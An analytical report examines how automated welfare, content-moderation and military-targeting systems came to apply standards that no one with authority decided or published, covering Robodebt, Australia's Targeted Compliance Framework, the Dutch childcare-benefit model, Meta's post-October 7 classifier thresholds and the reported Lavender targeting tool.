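In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found that many of the people involved in the scheme had known before it began that the plan did not match the law. In November 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, a journal for lawyers.

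In February 2015 the Department of Human Services sent a memo to the social services minister, Scott Morrison. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's account of the royal commission's findings, the department acknowledged in the memo that averaging would need a change in the law and would probably get people's fortnightly income wrong. It also linked averaging to 866,857 planned checks and savings of about $1 billion. Morrison authorized further work on the plan, but the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved on March 25 didn't mention averaging or the need to change the law.

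The anti-corruption commission later investigated six people over these events and others that followed. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It also found that in 2017 Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal agencies. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison.

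Robodebt is hard to classify as either an undecided change or an unpublished decision. Only Parliament could change the Social Security Act, and the proposal to the Cabinet committee did not mention that the scheme departed from it. One can therefore argue that the change was undecided, because nobody with authority over the rule knowingly chose the new one. But calling it undecided suggests that the departments failed to notice what they were doing, and they had legal advice on the exact point. The royal commission's preface, reprinted in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, describes both a rushed project in which people showed little interest in legality and "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. Such dishonesty and collusion amount to a decision by people who had no right to make it.

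The public began to find out in late 2016, when recipients and commentators criticized the inaccurate debts. The department paused the scheme in January 2017. That April the Ombudsman, whose office Wilson had misled during its investigation, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed. It continued until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) records that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced all debts that relied on averaging to zero. By then the government had wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), or about $2,000 each.

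Some recipients do under-report their earnings, and the department's staff could not have checked more than 800,000 cases by hand at a similar cost. The royal commission rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that officials had described averaging as an established practice when a recipient did not respond and there was no other information. Even if averaging had been an established practice, that would not have made it lawful. The department could have used the tax records to choose whom to ask and then found out what those people had earned in each fortnight. This would have taken more work and produced fewer debts.

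Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address the stage at which Cabinet was no longer aware of the rule. The commission recommended that new policy proposals state whether they need a change in the law, and that ministers receive any legal advice on that question with the proposals. It also recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, who in this case would have needed to see only the instruction to divide by 26.

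### A law that changed from "must" to "may"

In the second Australian case, the software stayed the same after the law changed. Most unemployed Australians have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks in return for income support. Since July 2018 the government has enforced these duties through the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system of escalating penalties that runs largely on software. People who repeatedly miss tasks enter a "penalty zone", where a first failure costs them one week's payment and a second costs two. After a third, their payment is cancelled, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

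Until April 2022, the law required cancellation at this last step. It said the government "must" impose the penalty if someone had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so an official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response even when the person had no reasonable excuse. The official notes on the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

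According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an officer at Services Australia, the agency that delivers the payments, still investigated whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer recorded that there was none, the software immediately cancelled the payment, as it had before. Officers reviewed every case, but they applied the old law. They did not consider the second question, and the system gave them no opportunity to.

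Between April 8, 2022 and July 4, 2024, the agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but an average of 16% of people using the employment service during most of that period. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

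That is fewer than 40 cancellations a month. The software kept applying the same rule, so a chart of cancellations before and after April 2022 could have been flat, and someone had to compare the software with the law to find the problem.

### How two agencies missed one word

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which wrote the policy, had itself asked for the new wording. But it told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the purpose was "to better reflect existing practice", so it had not planned any changes to processes.

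The department's policy team assumed that the lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the amendment's new wording meant. Each team had only half of the information needed to see that the automation conflicted with the wording. The lawyers later said that the amendment was never designed to support automated decisions.

Services Australia nearly caught the problem in April 2021. When it saw a draft of the bill, it emailed the department to ask for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". The two agencies met four days later. Afterwards the department wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had reached that view, and no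 further objections from the agency.

The department's explanation has some support, because the government also told Parliament, in the memorandum that accompanied the bill, that it did not expect processes to change. But in the same memorandum it said that officials would be able to withhold a penalty that was "not the appropriate response to the person's failure". Parliament enacted that broad discretion. Officials may have sincerely believed that "may" described their existing practice, even though that practice was to cancel every time.

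Later checks did not help because they relied on the same belief. The department tested new software releases against its business rules, but the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone tested the software against the law. Services Australia had a quality check for decisions that the law did not support, but the check relied on the assumption that the automatic cancellations were lawful, so it was unlikely to catch them.

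### From an oversight to a choice

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising the department on a different matter noticed the problem. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice on it. A draft of the advice arrived in March 2024, and in July the department's secretary, its most senior official, paused the cancellations. The department first told the public on November 28, in a note to published statistics, one day after its staff briefed the Ombudsman's office.

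For the first seventeen months, nobody appears to have known that the rule in operation no longer matched the written one. That is harder to say of the next ten. The Ombudsman thought it unclear whether the department should have stopped the cancellations as soon as it learned they might be unlawful, but found that by March 2024 it knew enough to act. The Ombudsman said the department "chose to continue the status quo" and left job seekers to bear the risk. During those last few months, the old standard, which was also unpublished, stayed in force because people with the power to suspend it had not yet done so.

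The pause did not cover a separate power to cancel payments when people did not reconnect with the employment service in time. The software cancelled another 45 people's payments under that power before the department paused those cancellations too in September 2024.

The system had other faults, which help explain why the agencies struggled to keep track of it. In April 2020, the department's technical staff found an error that had kept people in the penalty zone too long since 2018. A policy change led to a second error with the same effect, and together the two affected 1,165 people. The fixes the department released in August and September 2023 caused a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the system in 2025 and could give no assurance that its decisions were sound. These were ordinary software faults, and none involved machine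 learning.

The department accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations and acknowledged that it had not properly translated the law into the system in either 2018 or 2022. By December 1, 2025, a total of $872,963.80 had gone to 604 people, an average of about $1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman nevertheless found the process unfair, because people claiming further losses had to track down old records to prove the effects of the agencies' own mistake. The department accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations on this too, and in October 2026 it began inviting people to claim compensation.

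The power that caused the original problem is still paused. Simon Duggan, the department's secretary, wrote in August 2026 that it would stay paused until the department had put safeguards in place, with human involvement where the law requires discretion. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, he said he expected it to resume in the first quarter of 2027.

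The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations says it restarted two other penalties on October 26, 2026: suspensions for people who refuse work and cancellations for people who do not reconnect within four weeks. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the returning rules in a single year before the pause, far more than the 964. The advocacy organizations say the department has not shown how it fixed the decision-making. The department says it is making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training, according to *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026).

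The 2022 act also required the secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of legal safeguards on matters such as fairness, bias and privacy in digital employment services. The department drafted one, then deferred it after the Robodebt inquiry to keep it consistent with a government-wide approach to automation. The department consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and is still considering the responses, more than four years after Parliament imposed the duty.

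### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

Machine learning played a larger part in the Dutch case. The Netherlands helps parents with childcare costs by paying them in advance, based on their expected income and hours of care, and settling the difference later. Parents often make honest mistakes under this system, and there was also fraud. In 2013 the Dutch public learned that gangs had been bringing people from Bulgaria to register for benefits and then leave with the money. Members of parliament demanded a tougher approach from the tax administration, which pays the benefits.

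That year the tax administration introduced a risk classification model. It was trained on earlier applications known to be correct or incorrect, and it scored new ones by how likely they were to be incorrect. An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. They could look for errors in the file but could not judge whether the high score was justified.

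One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The written rule made lawful residence a condition for the benefit, but it did not treat foreign nationality as a sign that a claim was wrong. Under the operating rule, an applicant without Dutch nationality could get a higher score, and so a higher chance of being investigated, than a Dutch applicant with an otherwise identical claim. The tax administration cited the residence condition in its defense, but the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that the agency had not needed nationality for this purpose and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 the Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. The agency had stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018.

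Someone had to choose nationality as an input, so including it in the model was an unpublished decision. But the model was self-learning, so it adjusted how much nationality and every other fact counted as it received new examples, and no official had to approve the new weights. Amnesty warned that this could create a feedback loop, as in the hypothetical office that kept investigating the self-employed. We can't tell from the design alone how much a loop raised anyone's score.

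The model also did not set the size of the penalties. Dutch parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, the tax administration often reclaimed the entire year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Officials believed the law left them no choice, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019, when it ruled that they could reclaim a proportionate amount. People also selected many of the victims without the model. In one of the best-known cases, an anti-fraud team stopped the benefits of more than 200 families because they all used the same childminding agency.

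In 2017 one of the tax administration's own lawyers advised that it had acted improperly toward those families and should compensate them, but managers did not follow the advice. The wider scandal came to light through the parents and their lawyers, a report by the national ombudsman, two persistent members of parliament, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament itself and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

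A fairer model would have changed which parents the tax administration investigated. But until the court changed its reading of the law, a parent who was a few hundred euros short could still have received a bill for the whole year.

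## How have platforms' classifier settings departed from their published rules?

Unlike welfare agencies, which apply rules that a parliament wrote, social media companies write their own rules and control the software that enforces them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes its rules as the Community Standards, but how strictly it applies them depends partly on settings that users can't see. After October 7, 2023, Meta made some of those settings much stricter for posts from Israel and Gaza, and in January 2025 it announced a move toward less strict settings.

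### From score to removal

A moderation classifier is a model that scores each post by how likely it is to break a particular rule, such as the one on graphic violence. Suppose a platform's software removes every post that scores 0.9 or more, sends posts between 0.6 and 0.9 to human reviewers, and leaves the rest up. A news photograph of an airstrike scores 0.75, and a reviewer sees that it is journalism and keeps it up. If the platform lowers the removal threshold to 0.7, the software deletes the photograph without review. Lowering the threshold therefore removes more posts and also takes doubtful cases away from reviewers.

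Some removals depend on a match rather than a score. Meta keeps banks of images and videos that its staff have already assessed, and its software treats every matching upload the same way. This spares reviewers from watching the same killing thousands of times, but it also repeats any mistake in the bank with every copy.

A classifier can also fail to apply an exception in the written rule. Meta bans most images of uncovered female nipples but allows them for medical or educational purposes. The Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta launched in 2020 to review its decisions, describes one such failure in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). A nudity classifier removed an Instagram post meant to raise awareness of breast cancer symptoms, even though the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. On the Board's advice, Meta kept the exception the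 same but improved the software's ability to detect such context. In 30 days in early 2023, this helped send 2,500 more posts to reviewers instead of deleting them.

### Stricter settings after October 7

The Hamas-led attack of October 7 killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and the attackers took roughly 240 hostages. By mid-December, Israel's military response had killed more than 18,000 people in Gaza. Large amounts of violent footage appeared on Meta's platforms. UPI (2023) reported that in the first three days after the attack, the company removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 items, a daily rate over seven times that of the previous two months.

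Meta responded by lowering the removal thresholds of its classifiers for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying in content from Israel and Gaza, in every language. Meta told the Oversight Board that it was putting safety first. It expected to miss fewer violations at a time when it might not have enough reviewers, but the change also led to more wrongful removals.

The Wall Street Journal reported some of the thresholds that October, for Instagram comments rather than the graphic videos that the Board later considered. According to the Middle East Institute, the software normally had to be 80% certain before it acted against an inflammatory comment. Meta cut this threshold to 40% for Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone.

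If these scores were calibrated probabilities, each threshold implies a judgment about how bad a missed violation is compared with a wrongful removal. A threshold of 80% makes sense if wrongly removing a comment is four times as bad as missing a violation. A threshold of 40% makes sense if a miss is one and a half times as bad as a wrongful removal, and 25% makes sense if it is three times as bad. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 40% across the region therefore raised the relative weight Meta in effect gave to a miss sixfold, and lowering it to 25% for Palestinians raised that weight twelvefold.

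A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that the company needed a lower threshold for Palestinians' comments to get the same results as elsewhere, because more of them broke the rules, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. This would make sense if the aim was for readers everywhere to see about the same amount of abuse. But it meant that a comment with a score of 30% stayed up if it came from Tel Aviv but not if it came from Ramallah. When one group posts more violations, a platform can't protect all readers equally and also apply the same threshold to every commenter. Setting the thresholds means choosing between these aims, which is a policy decision.

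The settings for Israel may also have been weaker than they looked. The Intercept (2023), quoting the Journal, noted that Meta had not been using its Hebrew hostile speech classifier on Instagram comments because the company lacked the data to make it work properly. A threshold has no effect on comments that no classifier scores. In August 2024, Miranda Sissons of Meta told United Nations experts that the company had developed and launched a Hebrew hostile speech classifier. Both statements can be true, since Meta could have launched the classifier without using it on Instagram comments. Sissons (2024), in *Meta replies to UN Working Group on business & human rights letter*, also acknowledged that temporary measures could inadvertently limit harmless or even helpful content.

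The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* describes leaked messages in which a Meta engineer warned at the time that tougher moderation of Palestinians' Instagram comments could be "introducing a new bias into the system". Meta confirmed the measure and said a spike in hateful content from the Palestinian territories had made it necessary. The change was therefore deliberate, not an accident of retraining.

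### The video from Al-Shifa Hospital

In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed injured and lifeless people, including children, and the caption condemned the attack. Without any human review, Meta's software removed the post under the rule on graphic violence, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers gave a high probability that the post broke the rules.

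The user then appealed to the Oversight Board. After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the video again and could not tell whether it showed internal organs, which would have made it a violation. Meta also said the post should have stayed up either way, behind a warning screen, because the user had shared it to raise awareness. It restored the video with the screen and added a copy to a bank so that identical videos would stay up too.

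In its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, the Oversight Board overturned the original removal and suggested that the lower threshold may have made the error worse. But if the classifiers' confidence was as high as the rejected appeal implies, the software might have removed the video under the old threshold too. Part of the problem was also in the written rule, and raising the threshold would not have fixed it. The rule's stated purpose allowed graphic content that raised awareness of abuses, but its detailed provisions banned every video of visible internal organs outside a medical setting, whatever the reason for posting it.

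The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary and proportionate restrictions. It gave Meta some credit for withholding "strikes", the penalties that build up to account restrictions, when software removed a video because it matched one in a bank, but found this insufficient to protect people documenting possible war crimes. It also pointed out that the situation had changed by November. In the first days, Meta had to deal with terrorists broadcasting their own atrocities. The Al-Shifa video raised no such problem, and posts like it mattered more because few journalists could work in Gaza.

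### One hostage video, two rules

A companion case shows how banks and unannounced exceptions can change a rule. A Facebook user shared a video from October 7 of a woman begging her kidnappers for her life, and urged people to watch it to understand the horror of that day. Meta banned footage showing identifiable victims at the moment of a designated terrorist attack, even when the user condemned the attack. It had put this video in a bank and removed the post.

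Families of hostages, the Israeli government and news organizations were soon sharing such footage to raise awareness and to answer people who denied the attacks. Around October 20, Meta began to allow it, but only from accounts in its cross-check program, which guarantees selected users an extra human review before Meta removes their posts. Meta was unsure it had enough reviewers to do this for everyone. It extended the exception to all accounts on November 16, though only for new posts. For almost four weeks, then, whether Meta allowed a video could depend on which account posted it, even if the caption was the same.

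Meta had announced on October 13 that it would remove all such videos, and the public did not learn of the exception until December 5. For more than six weeks, Meta's published position was stricter than its actual one. In *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, the Oversight Board supported the exception but found that Meta should have moved faster and had not made its changing rules clear to users. Because Meta did not publish its decision to make the exception, some people who would have benefited from it did not know about it.

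### When did the emergency end?

Meta described the lower thresholds as temporary, but as of December 11, 2023, it had not returned them to their earlier levels. The Board reported this without making a formal recommendation. The Associated Press' *Meta’s Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos* (2023) reports that Meta had already restored both videos and replied that it would take no further action on them.

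In its human rights report for 2023, Meta (2024) called the measures "time-bound" and listed the adjusted thresholds among its temporary product changes. It gave no end date. In December 2024 it told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but did not say when. Meta (2025) confirmed in its next human rights report that it had discontinued the temporary product changes of 2023, again without giving a date. The lower thresholds therefore lasted at least about two months and could have lasted more than a year.

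Meta made this exception deliberately but set no end to it, much as the hypothetical benefits office did with its forty-day review limit. The comparison isn't perfect, because the office's backlog was over and the war was not. Meta may have had good reasons for keeping the thresholds low in December, and it knew they were still low, since it told the Board so. But there is no public sign that anyone weighed those reasons again after the first weeks, or that the company had settled in October what would have to happen before it raised the thresholds again.

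The effect on users is harder to establish. *Meta's Broken Promises* (Human Rights Watch, 2023) examined 1,050 cases in which platforms, mainly Instagram and Facebook, had taken down or suppressed posts about Israel and Palestine. All but one involved peaceful support for Palestinians. Human Rights Watch had asked the public for examples of any viewpoint, and it warned that the cases did not necessarily reflect the overall pattern. The cases also came from more than 60 countries, while the lower removal thresholds described to the Board applied only to Israel and Gaza, so many of the removals must have had other causes, such as Meta's broad ban on praising organizations it considers dangerous.

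The BBC found that engagement with the Facebook pages of 20 Palestinian news organizations fell by 77% in the year after the attack. It rose by 37% for 20 Israeli ones and by almost 100% for 30 Arabic-language news sources elsewhere. These figures can't separate the effects of Facebook's removals from those of its recommendations, because likes and comments depend on both. Axios' *Social media firms scramble to curb wartime misinformation* (2023) reported that Meta had also announced a lower threshold for blocking recommendations.

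### Relaxing the filters

In January 2025, Meta announced that its filters would need higher confidence before they removed a post. In the Chinese edition of its human rights report, Meta (2026) says it made that month's changes to respond to concerns about over-enforcement and to try to protect free expression.

Raising a threshold also leaves more rule-breaking posts up. Suppose a platform raises its removal threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, and 1,000 posts a day score between the two, with an average of 0.88. If the scores are calibrated, 120 harmless posts a day now stay up, but so do 880 that break the rules, unless a user or reviewer catches them. This could still be the right choice if the violations are mild and the harmless posts are important, but the platform has to make that judgment for each rule.

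The 2025 change improved on 2023 in that people with authority decided on it and the public knew from the start. But Meta announced that its filters would need "higher" confidence without saying how much higher. It also rewrote its hate speech policy that month and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". If Meta then removed fewer hateful posts, it could be because the written rule allowed more, the software needed more certainty, or both. To find out, someone would have to run the old and new thresholds on the same posts under the same written rule.

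A platform that removes fewer posts automatically has to rely more on user reports, and software filters those too. The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024) covers three pro-Palestinian items that users wanted Meta to remove. One had about 8 million views, and 937 people reported it. Meta closed the first report because its software had not ranked it highly enough for human review within 48 hours. Reviewers saw some of the later reports and found no violation. Software closed all the appeals in the three cases. The Board agreed that all three items should stay up, but a post that did call for violence could have passed through the same process.

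Meta's cross-check tags, which are meant to protect against wrongful removal, can also exempt accounts from rules by accident. In an appendix on its progress in the second half of 2024, Meta acknowledged that unnecessary tags can inadvertently block enforcement, and said it had tightened the permissions for them and limited the creation of new ones. An employee who adds a tag to prevent mistakes may not realize that it in effect exempts the account from a rule. That would be a change no one decided to make, and it would be much less visible than the January 2025 announcement.

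### Moderation by language models

Large language models could fix one of the faults in these cases, because current models can read a caption along with an image. They could recognize a post about breast cancer symptoms or a condemnation of an airstrike and apply the exception in the written rule. In a 2024 paper, the Board was cautious about generative AI in moderation. It called on companies to test new models in the languages their users speak, because good results in English can hide poor ones in other languages, such as Amharic.

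An emergency change would be harder to trace on a platform that moderates by prompt. In 2023, a journalist could compare classifier settings of 80% and 25%. With a prompt, the platform could get a similar effect by adding a sentence about erring on the side of removal, and a model update could shift the standard even if the prompt stayed the same. Undoing the change would also be harder than restoring an old number, because the platform would need the earlier prompt and the earlier model, or a set of test posts to check that the old standard had returned.

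### What platforms disclose about their errors

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. One of Meta's reports on Facebook under the act (Meta, 2024) covers October 2023 to March 2024. That period includes the first months of the war, but a serious local problem can leave a six-month average almost unchanged. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts and 5% of the removals are wrong. If the error rate rises to 25% for the 20,000 removals from a war zone, the overall rate rises only to 5.4%.

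In the breast cancer case, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the share that human reviewers later reversed. At the end of 2024, Meta still classed this as long-term work. It referred to its reports under the Digital Services Act and said it was preparing an overview of its accuracy data to share confidentially with the Board.

The Board also wanted Meta to describe how it sets the thresholds for removing a post, sending it to a reviewer or doing nothing. Meta considers this done, but the only thresholds it mentions in its summary of what it published are those for penalizing accounts. A user who knows how many strikes lead to a suspension still doesn't know who decides how certain the software must be before it removes a post.

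Even the reversal rate that the Board requested would miss some errors, because it counts only mistakes that a person has found. Human Rights Watch documented more than 300 cases in which users could not appeal a restriction on their account. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), users can now add context when they appeal a hate speech removal, which should help if a reviewer or the software considers it. In the Al-Shifa case, the software rejected the appeal based on a score, so Meta's statistics would have included no reversal until the Board chose the case.

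## Who set the tolerance for error and civilian deaths in AI-assisted targeting?

Like Meta, the Israeli military loosened its standards after October 7, 2023. It began to bomb lower-ranking fighters in Gaza and accepted more civilian deaths in each strike. Journalists later reported that officers had used software to find many of the targets. Targeting of this kind involves three tolerances: the score at which the software lists a person as a target, the error rate the military accepts for the whole list, and the number of expected civilian deaths officers may accept for each target. A commander can set the limit on civilian deaths by order and still leave the score and the error rate to the people who run the software.

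### What officers told +972 Magazine

The main account of the software is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools. All six are anonymous, and much of the detail about thresholds and review comes from one senior officer, called B in the article.

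According to the officers, a program called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It was trained on surveillance data on known members and gave high ratings to people whose data looked similar. In a book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests features such a machine could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

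B. said the system produced 37,000 potential targets at its peak, but the number depended on the score threshold. On days when officers ran out of people with high enough scores, they attacked people with lower ones because they were under constant pressure to find more targets. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to list police officers and civil defense workers. The threshold depended on the demand for targets, much as the cut-offs in Kentucky's unemployment offices depended on the number of free places.

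The definition also affected the training data. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers among the examples. Civilians who communicated in similar ways could then get higher scores, even if nobody changed the threshold.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred listed people by hand and judged that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was a man, since the military wings have no women. This check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man listed by mistake.

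The officers also described fixed limits on civilian deaths in strikes on junior militants. One said the limit was 20 in the first weeks, and another said it was 15. B. said it fell to five after a week and then rose again. B. said the limit of five made it difficult to bomb a man at home with his whole family.

Their accounts are not fully consistent. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Another said it took a few weeks before everyone on Lavender's list went into the software that tracked when targets came home. If the bombing ended after a week or two, much of it happened before the army approved the lists for general use.

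### What the accuracy check could show

If the sample contained 300 people, a result of 90% would have a margin of error of 3 to 4 percentage points. That is precise enough for the list the sample came from, but the result doesn't apply to a list made later with a lower threshold.

Suppose 20,000 people score above the original threshold, and 10% of them, or 2,000, are not militants. Officers then lower the threshold and add 10,000 people, of whom 40%, or 4,000, are not militants. The list now has 30,000 names and 6,000 errors, so its error rate has doubled to 20%. These figures are invented, but lowering the threshold should raise the real error rate too, because people with lower scores resemble known militants less. Unless someone draws a new sample, people will keep quoting the old error rate of 10%.

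It is also unclear what the reviewers counted as correct. +972 Magazine describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the other 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without being a fighter.

Even a correct name could lead to the wrong person. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, brother or someone else. If the target did so after the check, the sample would not have revealed the problem.

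The error rate and the civilian limit also compound each other. If 10 out of 100 strikes target the wrong person, and each strike is allowed to kill up to 20 others, those 10 strikes could kill 210 people, none of them militants.

### The military's denial

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify every target. It also said that its procedures require assessing the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually.

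Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the Israeli military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a private 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI center described something close to a scoring system, which found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. He did not name Lavender, so the lecture shows that the military had such a tool but not how officers used it in Gaza.

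### An order on civilian deaths

The evidence on civilian deaths is much stronger. For the New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024), Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reviewed dozens of military records and verified the orders with officers who knew their contents.

At 1 p.m. on October 7, the military leadership gave mid-ranking officers the authority to attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk up to five civilian deaths, and rarely ten or more. A senior officer told the Times that the leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel's existence was at stake.

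On October 8 the leadership issued another order, which allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. It removed this limit two days later. On November 5 it began to require special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after October 7, and said that its forces had consistently followed the law.

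However, officers rarely knew who was in a building, so they applied the limit of 20 to an estimate. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents remained in each. Officers then typically assumed that the same share remained in each building in the sector. If nine in ten residents had left a sector, a house with 16 prewar residents would count as holding one or two people.

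On November 16, a strike near Gaza City hit a house where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. Relatives had since moved in, and 52 people were inside. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. According to Kingsley, the military's formula would have produced an estimate of only a handful of civilians left in the building.

American officers began warning their Israeli counterparts about the model in November. Israeli air force analysts also urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to check for civilians, but for several weeks little or nothing changed. Officers could hardly measure the model's accuracy, because the military rarely tried to count the civilians its strikes had killed. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

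### Which tolerances did commanders choose?

Commanders with the authority to set the civilian limit chose it, knew what they were changing and put it in a written order. They did not publish the order, and Kingsley's article first reported it more than fourteen months later. Software did not cause the decision, since according to +972 Magazine the army approved Lavender's lists for general use about two weeks after the order. The order created the demand for software, because once officers could attack every low-ranking fighter, they used up much of the military's list of vetted targets within days, and many were under pressure to propose a certain number of new targets each day.

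It is harder to say who accepted the error rate. If +972 Magazine's sources are right, the army checked a sample, accepted that one in ten people listed would be there by mistake, and told officers to go ahead. That would also be a decision, although the sources do not name who made it. But at least eight officers told the Times that units varied in how much they checked. Some officers confirmed a target only if they overheard the person talking about their role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said other units accepted anyone listed in Lavender.

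The military denies that this was its policy and says superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. If both the military and the three officers are right, those units were applying a standard that the leadership had not approved, so the standard changed in practice without a decision to change it. The leadership would not have chosen the error rate, but it would not have controlled it either.

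Neither investigation found an order that set a threshold for the score. B. describes officers lowering the threshold when they ran short of targets. They knew this would list more people, and whoever was demanding more targets presumably knew it too. But nobody with authority seems to have decided how strong the evidence against someone had to be.

This conclusion rests mostly on B. The Times, which spoke to 16 soldiers and officials about the military's databases, describes Lavender as a list of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. That description is closer to the IDF's version. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* infers that the military probably has a threshold for deciding whether a strike is warranted.

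The clearest example of a choice made far down the hierarchy comes from an officer who told +972 Magazine that, when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system "totally of my own accord". He said this made sense to him at the time but in retrospect seemed a serious decision, and that senior officers were not making such decisions.

### Standards that form through use

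In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), the political scientists Bode and Huelss argue that weapons can change standards without a public debate. They distinguish fundamental norms, such as human rights, from procedural norms, such as efficiency, which reflect an organization's sense of what works. People usually expect procedures to put fundamental norms into practice, but Bode and Huelss argue that procedural norms can also shape fundamental ones. As a military develops, tests and uses a weapon, its staff get used to a way of working and can come to see what is efficient as right. Most of this happens out of public view, and diplomats who later try to negotiate a rule find that a practice already exists.

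At least 89 militaries use air defense systems that can detect and shoot down aircraft and missiles. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) cataloged 28 of these systems and studied four that had brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. As designers automated one task after another, operators went from controlling the weapons to supervising them. Bode and Watts conclude that militaries came to accept this smaller role as appropriate, though no policymaker ever stated it as a standard.

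Their most detailed case is the American Patriot missile system. In automatic mode, once the crew puts it into a ready state, it can fire unless someone stops it within seconds. In two of its eleven engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognizing radar-seeking missiles covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria make the system less likely to miss a real missile but more likely to mistake a friendly jet for one. Whoever wrote them was trading one error off against the other, much like someone setting a threshold.

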